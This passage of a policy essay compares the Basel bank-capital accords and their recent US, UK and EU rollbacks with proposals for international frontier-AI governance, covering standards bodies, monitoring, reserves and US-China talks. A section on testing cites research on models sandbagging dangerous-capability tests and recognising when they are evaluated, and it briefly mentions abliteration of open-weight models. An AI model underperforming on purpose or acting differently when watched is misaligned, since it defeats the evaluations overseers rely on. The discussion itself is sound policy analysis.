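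The treatment of mortgage servicing rights would change more. A bank earns fees by collecting payments on home loans that investors own, and it records the right to those fees as an asset. The asset can lose value quickly when homeowners refinance, so Basel III makes banks deduct any holding above a limit from their common equity. The agencies would drop the deduction and apply a risk weight of 250%. A bank with $100 million of these rights above the limit must now deduct the full amount, but after the change it would need $20 million of capital against them at the 8% minimum.

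Two changes would tighten the rules. Banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would have to count most unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital. This requirement would be phased in over five years and would close the gap that Silicon Valley Bank had used. The largest banks would also have to calculate parts of the surcharge from averages over the year. At present they can lower it by shrinking briefly at the end of December.

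The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to publish the proposals, with Barr against. He called them "unnecessary and unwise" and argued that the United States could adopt the Basel reforms without materially weakening its capital rules. The comment period closed on 18 June.

Bowman told a House committee on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules soon, but she gave no new estimate of their effect. According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter that cites the official meeting notice, the board will vote on 10 December. The cuts remain proposals until then, but the board backed them by six to one in March and seems unlikely to reject them.

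### Britain and the EU wait for Washington

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to apply the 2017 rules from January 2026. In January 2025 it postponed this to January 2027. It said the extra year would allow time for American plans, whose timing was uncertain, to become clearer, and it also cited competitiveness and growth. In July 2025 it proposed a further year's delay, to January 2028, for the rules on internal models for trading.

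A few months before the first delay, the authority had estimated that the whole package would raise major banks' tier 1 requirements by less than 1% on average, so the average burden on British banks can't explain the delay. The increase could still be large at a bank that trades a lot, and London's trading business competes directly with New York's. Parliament had also given the authority a secondary objective in 2023, to help the British economy's growth and international competitiveness, so its officials were doing what legislators had asked.

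The EU applied the lending rules in January 2025, without waiting for the United States. But its legislation lets the European Commission postpone the trading rules by up to two years, or soften them, if other large jurisdictions depart from the standard. The Commission used that power in 2024 to move the start from 2025 to 2026, and again in 2025 to move it to 2027. Both times it cited American delay and the need for fair competition between European and foreign banks.

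The EU also softened the lending rules it did apply. Few European companies have credit ratings, so most would have a risk weight of 100% when a bank works out its output floor. Until the end of 2032, banks may use 65% for unrated companies that they judge safe using their own models. The table compares the capital needed for each $100 lent to a sound, unrated company with no listed securities. It assumes the bank makes only such loans, the output floor has reached its full level, and American regulators settle on a weight of 65%.

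| | Capital at the 8% minimum |
|---|---|
| Basel standard, bank without models | $8.00 |
| Basel standard, bank with models, at the floor | $5.80 |
| American proposal, no models allowed | $5.20 |
| EU until the end of 2032, bank with models, at the floor | $3.77 |

For this loan, a large American bank would need less capital than Basel's floor requires but more than a European bank would. American bankers who say Europe is laxer and Europeans who say America has not kept its promise can therefore both be right.

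Canada had applied most of the package by 2024. In February 2025, amid uncertainty over American tariffs, its supervisor stopped the output floor from rising above 67.5% and set no new date for the increase. Switzerland applied the whole package, including the trading rules, in January 2025, two years after the collapse of Credit Suisse. Japan's large banks had switched to the new rules in 2024. Neither Switzerland nor Japan waited for the United States, though their banks compete with American ones.

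### The case that the rules were too strict

Many people who welcome these changes see them as repairs. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes this view of the American proposals. The argument is strong against the 2023 draft, because its 16% increase is hard to reconcile with the governors' promise of no significant rise. That promise applied to the world as a whole, so some countries could expect increases, but the American agencies added the extra 20 percentage points on home loans on their own initiative.

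The argument that the agencies were correcting errors in the 2023 draft works less well as a defence of the final numbers. Removing the draft's excess would bring the change in capital requirements down to about zero, but the agencies went further and chose a cut. Some of them say openly that they want banks to take more risk. In *Comptroller Gould Statement on Notice of Proposed Rulemakings* (2026), the head of one of the three agencies described the proposals as a step in "resetting the risk tolerance for the banking system". That is a legitimate aim for a government, but it is different from fixing errors.

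Bowman's argument about overlap involves the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in an imagined recession. The Federal Reserve uses the result to set a buffer for that bank. Before any surcharge, an American bank with a projected loss of 3.5% of risk-weighted assets needs common equity of 8%, compared with 7% under Basel's flat buffer.

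The new Basel rules can increase this buffer even when the projected loss stays the same. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion and a projected loss of $35 billion, so its buffer is 3.5% of those assets. The new trading and operational-risk rules then raise its risk-weighted assets to $1,100 billion. If the buffer stays at 3.5%, the bank needs $38.5 billion to cover the same $35 billion loss. The new Basel charge for trading risk is also meant to cover some of the trading losses already counted in the test.

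So the duplication is real, and it justifies an increase well below 16%. But the regulators could have left the international standard alone and dealt with the duplication inside the stress test, for instance by recalculating the buffer as 3.2% of the larger total. They have also been changing the test. On 30 September 2026 the board voted, again by six to one, to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for comments on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes requirements steadier but doesn't lower them over time. Publishing the models is riskier, because banks that know how the test works can choose assets that do well in it, much as they chose assets to suit the 1988 risk weights.

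In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies also stress that capital in the banking system, though expected to "modestly decrease", would remain substantially higher than before 2007. They are right, since cutting Basel III's common equity requirement of 7%, including the buffer, by 4.8% would leave about 6.7%, more than three times what the old rules required in practice. None of the proposals in Washington, London or Brussels would come close to undoing the 2010 reform. But the 2007 requirements are a weak standard for comparison, because many banks that met them needed rescuing in 2008.

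### Has the race resumed?

American officials mostly worry about competition from lightly regulated lenders, most of them American, rather than from the competitor in Dale's account. Bowman's main complaint is that high requirements have pushed mortgages and business loans out of banks and into these firms. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the new rules to reopen the mortgage market to banks. The Basel Committee writes rules only for banks, so no agreement among bank supervisors could solve this problem, even if every other country applied the 2017 package in full.

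Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky opened a House hearing in December 2025 by complaining that American regulators make banks keep more capital than other countries' standards require. Bowman also mentioned the competitiveness of banks. Neither claimed that other countries had recently loosened their rules and forced the United States to respond, which is how a race to deregulate would normally begin.

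The evidence that international competition contributed to the delays is much better in Britain and the EU. Officials there publicly cited American delay as a reason for their own, and they delayed most in the markets where their banks compete with American ones. Small companies typically borrow from a nearby bank, and the EU tightened its lending rules without waiting for other countries. But a pension fund can get a price for an interest-rate swap from JPMorgan as easily as from Barclays or BNP Paribas, and both Britain and the EU held back the trading rules. Those rules are also unusually hard to build into a bank's systems. That difficulty may explain some of the delay, but not the law that ties the European start date to what other countries do.

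These delays look more like waiting for rivals than undercutting them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 2 if it and its rivals all apply the trading rules, gains 1 if it waits while they apply them, gains nothing if everyone waits, and loses 1 if it applies them alone. It does better to apply the rules if its rivals do (2 against 1) and to wait if they wait (0 against −1). In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better to be lax in both cases. Britain and the EU have kept their commitment to the rules and set new dates, as we would expect if they were waiting, although a government that never meant to apply the rules might do the same for a few years.

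Of the four explanations for the 1988 accord, Simmons's and Singer's fit these events best. Simmons's account implies that other countries might copy the leader if it loosened its rules, and Britain and the EU have at least copied its delay. In Singer's account, regulators want strict rules when confidence in banks has fallen. The United States proposed its strictest version four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed and abandoned it as the memory faded, while Switzerland, which had a larger bank failure, kept to its timetable. The shared-problem account fits the fact that the rules slipped in the business with the most foreign competition. Oatley and Nabors's account fits less well, because the country that had pressed hardest for a high output floor in 2017 was the last of the large ones to adopt anything.

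The United States may also be losing interest in the committee itself. In March Bowman said she would question whether the country should take part if the committee demanded "blind adherence". The committee doesn't demand this, since it has always left room for national differences and has never punished anyone. But Dombret had made German consent in 2017 conditional on full American implementation, and nine years later the official in charge of that implementation was arguing that consistency with the standard was the wrong question.

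A final American rule would remove the reason Britain and the EU gave for waiting. If they then start the trading rules in 2027 and 2028 as planned, the delays will only have postponed those rules by a few years. If they lower their own requirements to match the American cuts, they will be engaging in the competitive deregulation that the supervisors of 1988 set out to prevent, and the United States will have less reason to keep its requirements where they are.

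## Proposals to regulate frontier AI on the Basel pattern

Even after the delays and cuts, large banks have far more capital than they had in 2007, and several people want something like the Basel accords for frontier AI. They have borrowed three separate ideas from bank regulation:

- a committee of national technical bodies that agrees on minimum safety standards
- oversight of dangers that build up across the whole industry
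- a financial reserve that each developer must hold against harm from its models

People often treat these as one idea, but each could exist without the others. For example, a committee could agree on a safety test without asking any company for money, and one country could require a reserve without consulting anyone.

### A committee that sets minimum standards

Pablo Hernández de Cos argued for international cooperation on AI in January 2024, when he chaired the Basel Committee and ran the Bank of Spain. *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) quotes him as saying that cooperation on financial stability was "really remarkable" and that people working on AI could "to a certain extent leverage from this experience". Retail Banker International reported this as a call to use financial regulation as a "key blueprint", which is stronger than the words Prakash quotes.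 The quoted remarks don't describe a body, a test or a timetable. *Managing AI in banking* (Hernández de Cos, 2024), from April of that year, discusses how banks themselves use AI.

Financial officials have since raised the release of AI models directly. In an August letter to the G20's finance ministers, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked authorities to support safe model release "on a global basis" (FSB, 2026). He said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. His main worry was cyberattacks on the financial system.

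In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, propose a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. It would look for weaknesses, coordinate national authorities in a crisis and deal directly with the largest AI companies. They also propose a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) summarises the plan on one page.

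The board Bremmer and Suleyman propose would have more power than the Financial Stability Board or the Basel Committee, neither of which can give a government orders. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman also want AI companies to sign the agreements, and they think the rules must cover every country because one gap could be enough for disaster. Rules that need every country can't start the way the 1988 accord did, with twelve countries and others free to copy it later.

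Some of the technical bodies that could form a committee already exist. By August 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had AI safety institutes, which are government bodies with their own technical experts. Some of these institutes test models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups in which the institutes could write standards.

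| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The existing worldwide standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

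The Seoul group most resembles the supervisors of 1988 because it is small, fairly like-minded and well supplied with experts, but it leaves out China, which might reject its standards as illegitimate. The worldwide committee has 39 participating members but typically revises a standard only every five years, which is very slow for AI. The paper recommends using all three groups at once for different standards.

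AI companies have asked for a standards body too. At a meeting of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should agree, provided that civil society takes part and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force as precedents, though it wrongly says the committee was created after 2008, and only the task force can punish a country. The paper also focuses largely on competition and access to computing power, so such a body could borrow Basel's methods and do little for safety.

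In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes limiting common rules to the most dangerous AI models. He argues that after 2008 countries agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the world. This is true of the surcharge on the largest banks but not of the minimum capital requirement, which covers every internationally active bank. The rules would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and can do much more than earlier ones. They would cover loss of human control and biological, cyber and military misuse. Unlike the Basel accords, the agreement would be binding, and Stauffacher expects most countries to refuse it unless they also get access to the technology.

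### Watching the whole industry

A test of one model can't show that several companies depend on the same faulty component. Banks had a similar problem in 2007. Each bank's credit lines to its off-balance-sheet vehicles looked safe until investors stopped buying commercial paper from many vehicles at once.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a two-layer warning system for this kind of danger. It would cover the models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and face fewer rules.

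The first layer would get warnings to people who can act on them. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. A government coordinator would rank the reports and send each to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would plan its responses in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. In the United States, Mehta would have two Commerce Department agencies act as coordinator. Neither can legally demand such reports, so he would start with a voluntary trial.

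The second layer sets how tightly a company must restrict a model. Mehta calls these restrictions "buffers", but they consist of testing, time and limits on use, not money. They depend on three measures:

- **Compute-at-risk** is the computing power used in training × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system so far.
- **Weighted testing hours** count the time experts spend trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester works for the company or has limited access to the model.
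- **The robustness score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and on long tasks.

Mehta gives an invented example. Training a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator instead uses the top of each estimate's range, 0.85 and 0.25.

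| | Model's result | Threshold for the strictest group |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | The group starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The company's secrecy puts the model in the strictest group, where it fails both requirements. The company must stop using the model to write code for its products, stop adding users, and bring in independent evaluators.

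The model is 412 weighted hours short of the requirement. An hour of testing by the company's own staff counts as 0.3, so they would need another 1,373 hours, while fully independent testers with full access would need only 412. This gives the company a reason to let outsiders in. But it could still meet the whole requirement with 3,333 hours from its own staff alone. A separate minimum for independent hours would prevent this.

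Some events would trigger tighter controls before the regular measures caught up. One is a model crossing a danger threshold that the company or regulator declared in advance. Another is a pattern across companies, such as the same way of bypassing a model's safeguards working at two companies within one reporting period, or several companies crossing a danger threshold at about the same time.

Mehta's last trigger is a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast total compute-at-risk is growing at the most important companies, along with test results and danger thresholds crossed. He models it on a Basel III buffer that regulators can raise when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose how. Requirements would relax when progress slowed.

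A weakness of the index is that it measures autonomy relative to the leading system. If every company's models became twice as autonomous at once, their relative scores would stay the same and compute-at-risk would not rise. The increase would show up only in the test results and danger thresholds. If instead one rival built a model twice as autonomous as the current leader, the example model's compute-at-risk would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the strictest group without having changed. A fixed scale would avoid both problems.

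Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks gamed risk weights. He proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, an idea he borrows from the output floor, and each company would publish both its own figure and the standard one. He concedes that nobody can yet measure the links between AI companies well, and that the numbers could create false confidence.

### A reserve against harm

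Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, proposes requiring each developer to set money aside in proportion to the danger from its models. In his example, the reserve is a share of the revenue from selling the models' output.

| Kind of model | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Narrow model, with mathematical proof that over 80% of its outputs are correct | 1–3% |
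| General frontier model that has passed outside tests | 5–10% |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

These percentages are illustrations, not based on any estimate of likely losses, though the supervisors of 1988 gave no such estimate for their 8% either. At 35%, a developer earning $20 billion a year would have to set aside $7 billion. The developer could not use this money in its business, whereas a bank can use its capital. A true capital requirement would hardly affect a developer that had raised most of its money by selling shares.

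The best argument for the reserve is that it rewards safer models. If the $7 billion earns 4% in government bonds but the company's investors want 12%, the reserve costs them $560 million a year. Qualifying for a 10% reserve would save $400 million of that, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much each year on testing and safer design. Chatwell accepts that the worst harms are not financial, but he thinks regulators can probably influence companies only through money. His formula would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally or gave away, since neither brings in revenue.

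The reserve works much less well as compensation. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus. The $7 billion would cover about 0.04% of that sum, and no single company could afford a reserve that covered most of it.

Some harms would be too large for any reserve to cover. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that bank capital works because all losses are in money, so a dollar of capital can cover a dollar of loss from any source. An AI system could leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in one session, and there is no agreed way to add up these harms. This objection is not decisive, because governments put a money value on lives when they weigh the costs of safety rules.

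Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. If a bank with $8 million of capital loses $5 million, its depositors still get everything they are owed. If a model helps someone kill people, the developer can only compensate the survivors. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, perhaps no court could make the developer pay. The paper concludes that such harm must be prevented by making the catastrophic action impossible.

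Other proposals would raise more money by spreading the loss. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and require them to buy insurance, as with nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers and investors would have reason to demand safer practices because their own money would be at stake, but they too would pay only after the harm.

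### A case study and its author's doubts

*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (26 July 2023) is a case study of the Basel accords for people working on AI and biosecurity standards, based on about six weeks of work and interviews with experts. It attributes the accords' success partly to a clear problem, since supervisors knew what a banking crisis looked like and recent failures had alarmed them. It also stresses American pressure, the concentration of most of the world's bank capital in a few countries, a permanent staff, and a willingness to start with a simple standard and improve it.

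The author nevertheless doubted that Basel-style standards for AI should be a priority before experts had done much more to agree on the dangers. Such standards seemed less likely to succeed without a series of serious but survivable accidents, and agreeing on them would take too long for anyone to rely on them to slow AI down. The author still saw value in voluntary standards, because they could build the staff and working habits that a later accord would need. The author held all these views tentatively.

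Agreement on the dangers has grown since then. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds the major powers beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, despite their rivalry over chips and trade. Governments have also founded the safety institutes, which could supply the staff the author thought was missing. But it is easier to agree that something is dangerous than to agree on how to measure it. In 2025, as Mehta notes, the American institute was renamed and given a narrower job, with its evaluations concentrating on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. That leaves less room for work on loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate.

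### How an AI accord would run

None of these proposals contains a full draft of an accord. Combined with the history of banking, they suggest the following order:

1. **A few countries start.** They should include the main developers' home countries or the largest markets. Two could go first, as Britain and the United States did in 1987.
2. **Their technical bodies agree on a test.** They decide which models it covers, what counts as a failure and how much access testers get. Each body then tests the same models to see whether the results match.
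3. **They set a minimum.** A model must reach it before a company sells the model or uses it widely inside the business. Any country may demand more.
4. **Each country writes the minimum into national law** by an agreed date, and its own regulator enforces it.
5. **Members review one another**, as in banking. Mehta suggests a public "AI-Basel dashboard" of each country's progress. Reviewers could also repeat the test on a few models, which would expose a lenient regulator that a review of legal texts would miss.
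6. **Members open their markets to developers that comply**, including those from countries outside the accord.

The test would need a lot of data. Suppose the minimum standard allows a model to give dangerous help in no more than one in 1,000 attempts to obtain it. A model exactly at that limit would still get through 300 attempts without a failure about 74% of the time, and through 3,000 attempts about 5% of the time. Even then, two countries could reach different results if one had more skilled testers, so they would have to agree on testing methods as well as the limit.

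Access to member countries' markets gives developers elsewhere a reason to comply. A developer that makes $1 billion a year from customers in those countries would gain by passing a test that cost it $200 million, even if its own government never joined. If those customers were worth only $100 million, it would stay out of those markets. The first members therefore need a large combined market, as New York and London had in banking.

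The strongest argument for this plan is that it needs neither a treaty nor a world regulator. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists more ambitious proposals, including a framework convention and a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI, but governments would have to negotiate and probably ratify these before any rule took effect. The British and American deal and the committee's first draft together took little more than a year. Mehta thinks that agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would already do a lot to discourage companies from moving to laxer countries. The technical bodies could also revise the test as models improved, without another ratification.

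A Basel-style accord wouldn't need a treaty, but it would still need national laws. Bank regulators could carry out the 1988 accord because they already had power over banks, while many AI institutes can only ask companies to cooperate. Stauffacher's binding agreement would take longer to reach, but countries would find it harder to abandon their commitments. Under a Basel-style accord, they could postpone the rules without breaking a treaty, as Britain and the EU did with Basel's trading rules.

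## Whether the conditions that made the 1988 accord possible hold for frontier AI

The supervisors who wrote the 1988 accord had advantages that those writing an AI accord might lack. They could measure a bank's capital. Two of their countries controlled the financial centres that every large international bank needed. American banks wanted foreign rivals under the same rules, and most supervisors already had trained staff and some authority at home. They also had decades to correct their mistakes.

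### A minimum that two regulators can measure alike

Supervisors could check from a bank's accounts whether it met the 1988 minimum of 8%. Two supervisors who applied the same definitions to the same accounts would get much the same ratio, even though the 8% figure had little scientific basis and banks learned to make their risks look smaller. The minimum for total capital is still 8%.

Nobody has a comparable number for AI. Governments and companies came closest to a shared commitment in the Paris Call, which they signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But it names no test or score, and Stanciuc (2026)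 points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories share no risk limits.

Existing laws do set numerical thresholds, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. A company can calculate this amount about as reliably as a bank can add up its assets. But the thresholds only determine which models the rules cover, and a model above a threshold may be safer than one below it.

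A test of what a model can do is more informative and much harder to standardise. Suppose an accord requires special safeguards for any model that solves more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. The test has 100 tasks. One model always solves 20 of them and never solves another 40. On each of the remaining 40, it has a one in four chance every time it tries. If the tester allows *n* tries and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score is

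20 + 40 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

| Tries allowed per task | Expected score | Result against a limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Below |
| 4 | 47% | Below |
| 5 | 51% | Above |
| 7 | 55% | Above |

A regulator who allows the model one try reports a score of 30%, while one who allows seven tries reports 55%, even though both tested the same model honestly. The score could rise further if a tester gave the model better tools or spent a month improving its instructions.

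The right number of tries depends on the danger. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and try again, so the higher score from several tries is closer to the real threat. The score on a single try matters more for someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus, who may not know a good answer from a bad one and could lose weeks in a laboratory with each failure. A regulator who wanted to protect a national champion could choose four tries and defend the choice on technical grounds, much as a bank supervisor can approve a generous internal model.

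Even a low score from a careful tester may be misleading, because a model can perform below its ability. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that two leading models could, when instructed, fail questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. The experiment doesn't show that models hide their abilities unprompted.

To behave differently during a test, a model would first have to notice that it was being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. In a pair with one of each, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this. Banks also behave differently when a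 supervisor is watching, but a supervisor can read a bank's accounts without changing what is in them.

Tests also become outdated quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for measuring how well models program. In February 2026 the company said the test was no longer useful, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, as Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The test had lasted eighteen months, compared with nearly four decades for the 8% capital minimum. A test of dangerous abilities could fail sooner if regulators published it, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't check the regulators' work.

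Supporters of an accord reply that regulators can set the test method as well as the limit. They could require seven tries, a standard set of tools and a stated number of expert hours, and replace the tasks every few months. The Basle Committee also used rough risk weights rather than wait for a perfect measure of risk. This seems a good answer to the problem of two honest regulators getting different scores, but it is a weaker answer to hidden abilities, because regulators using the same method would all miss them.

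### Countries that can deny access

The British and American regulators had leverage in 1987 because every large international bank needed offices in London or New York.

Control over the inputs to AI is, if anything, more concentrated. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, largely to American designs. American companies also own much of the world's cloud computing, which lets developers rent chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

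But these restrictions exist to keep China behind, so they don't reward a Chinese developer for making a safer model. To use chips as regulators in London and New York used banking licences, the US government would have to promise to allow their sale to any developer that met the common standard. It has shown that access is negotiable. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers, though in return he asked for a quarter of the revenue rather than safety commitments.

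The United States has the most leverage, but it is also reluctant to use it. In 1987 American officials were pressing Japan to raise its bank capital standards. In September 2026 Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He answered "Why would I want to do anything?" when asked about cooperating with China, and described a race with China in which there is no second place.

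Shutting out an unsafe developer would also protect a country less than shutting out an unsafe bank. Many Chinese companies, and some Western ones, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country can stop its businesses from buying such a model but can hardly stop a criminal from using it. The signers of the Paris Call acknowledged part of this problem when they mentioned "abliteration", a way of editing an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A ban would reduce the income of a developer that stayed outside the accord, but much of the danger from its models would remain.

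### What China would do

China could stay out of an AI accord more easily than Japan could have stayed out of the Basel accord in 1987. Its developers have a huge home market, and they can sell or give their models to every country that doesn't join. If China did stay out, American companies would tell Congress, as American banks did in 1986, that strict rules were driving customers to foreign competitors. The pressure on Congress might be greater this time, because the companies could argue that military power was at stake as well as market share.

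If China joined, members would need a way to check one another's promises, and those checks would have to be more reliable if members believed that only the winner counts. Suppose two countries that race each end up at −2, and each gets 0 if both keep an agreement. A country that keeps the agreement while the other secretly cheats ends up at −3. It should still prefer the agreement to the race as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below two in three. If being overtaken would leave it at −20 instead of −3, the chance must be below one in ten. Inspectors who could reduce that chance would need to see the other country's best models, which neither side wants to show a military rival. And if the group worked by consensus, as the Basel Committee does, China and the United States could each block any rule.

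The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's term for talks on AI, with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

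Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he hoped to build a channel with China for warning of risks and to exchange methods of testing models (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, 2026). On 17 November, the Chinese official who chaired the summit's preparatory meetings said members had reached an important consensus on AI, referring in general terms to safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026).

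A shared testing method would matter more than the channel because it would let each country judge the other's claims, though neither would amount to a minimum standard. The channel does deal with incident response, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* identifies as a suitable subject for a group that includes China.

Those who would start AI safety rules without China can cite the Basel accord, which began with twelve countries and was followed by about a hundred. Britain may offer a way to bring in more countries. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), it wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meetings of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The G20 works slowly and by consensus, but it gave the Basel Committee its instructions after the financial crisis.

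### Companies that want their rivals bound

After American regulators proposed stricter rules, American banks campaigned for an international accord so that foreign banks would face the same rules.

An AI company could find itself in the same position. Suppose a government requires a test that costs the company $50 million and delays its new model by two months, during which it loses another $1 billion of business to a rival that does not have to take the test. A rule that also covered the rival would prevent the $1 billion loss, so the company has a strong reason to lobby for one. But if the company has only promised voluntarily to run the test, it can protect itself more cheaply by cutting the test short.

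The main American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the text leaves open putting the same steps into law later.

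*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the pledge and circulated the draft. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes a one-page document with no penalties and, at first, no dates. Bank lobbyists were the first to reach the Basel negotiators, but the first draft of the AI accord was written by a company that it would cover.

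The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
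| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets, and an auditor could find that each company had met its own. The banking equivalent would be for each bank to choose its own capital requirement and hire an accountant to confirm that it complied.

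The Paris Call covers a different group of companies.

| Company | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Signed | Not on the list |
| Microsoft | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Attended, did not sign | Not on the list |
| Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face | Not on the list | Signed |
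| Any Chinese developer | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The Paris list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's version, dated 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither version includes the United States or China, though Bessent took part in the discussions.

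The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits it. In the body of the declaration, developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", which lets each developer decide when evaluation is appropriate. They promise more firmly to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use.

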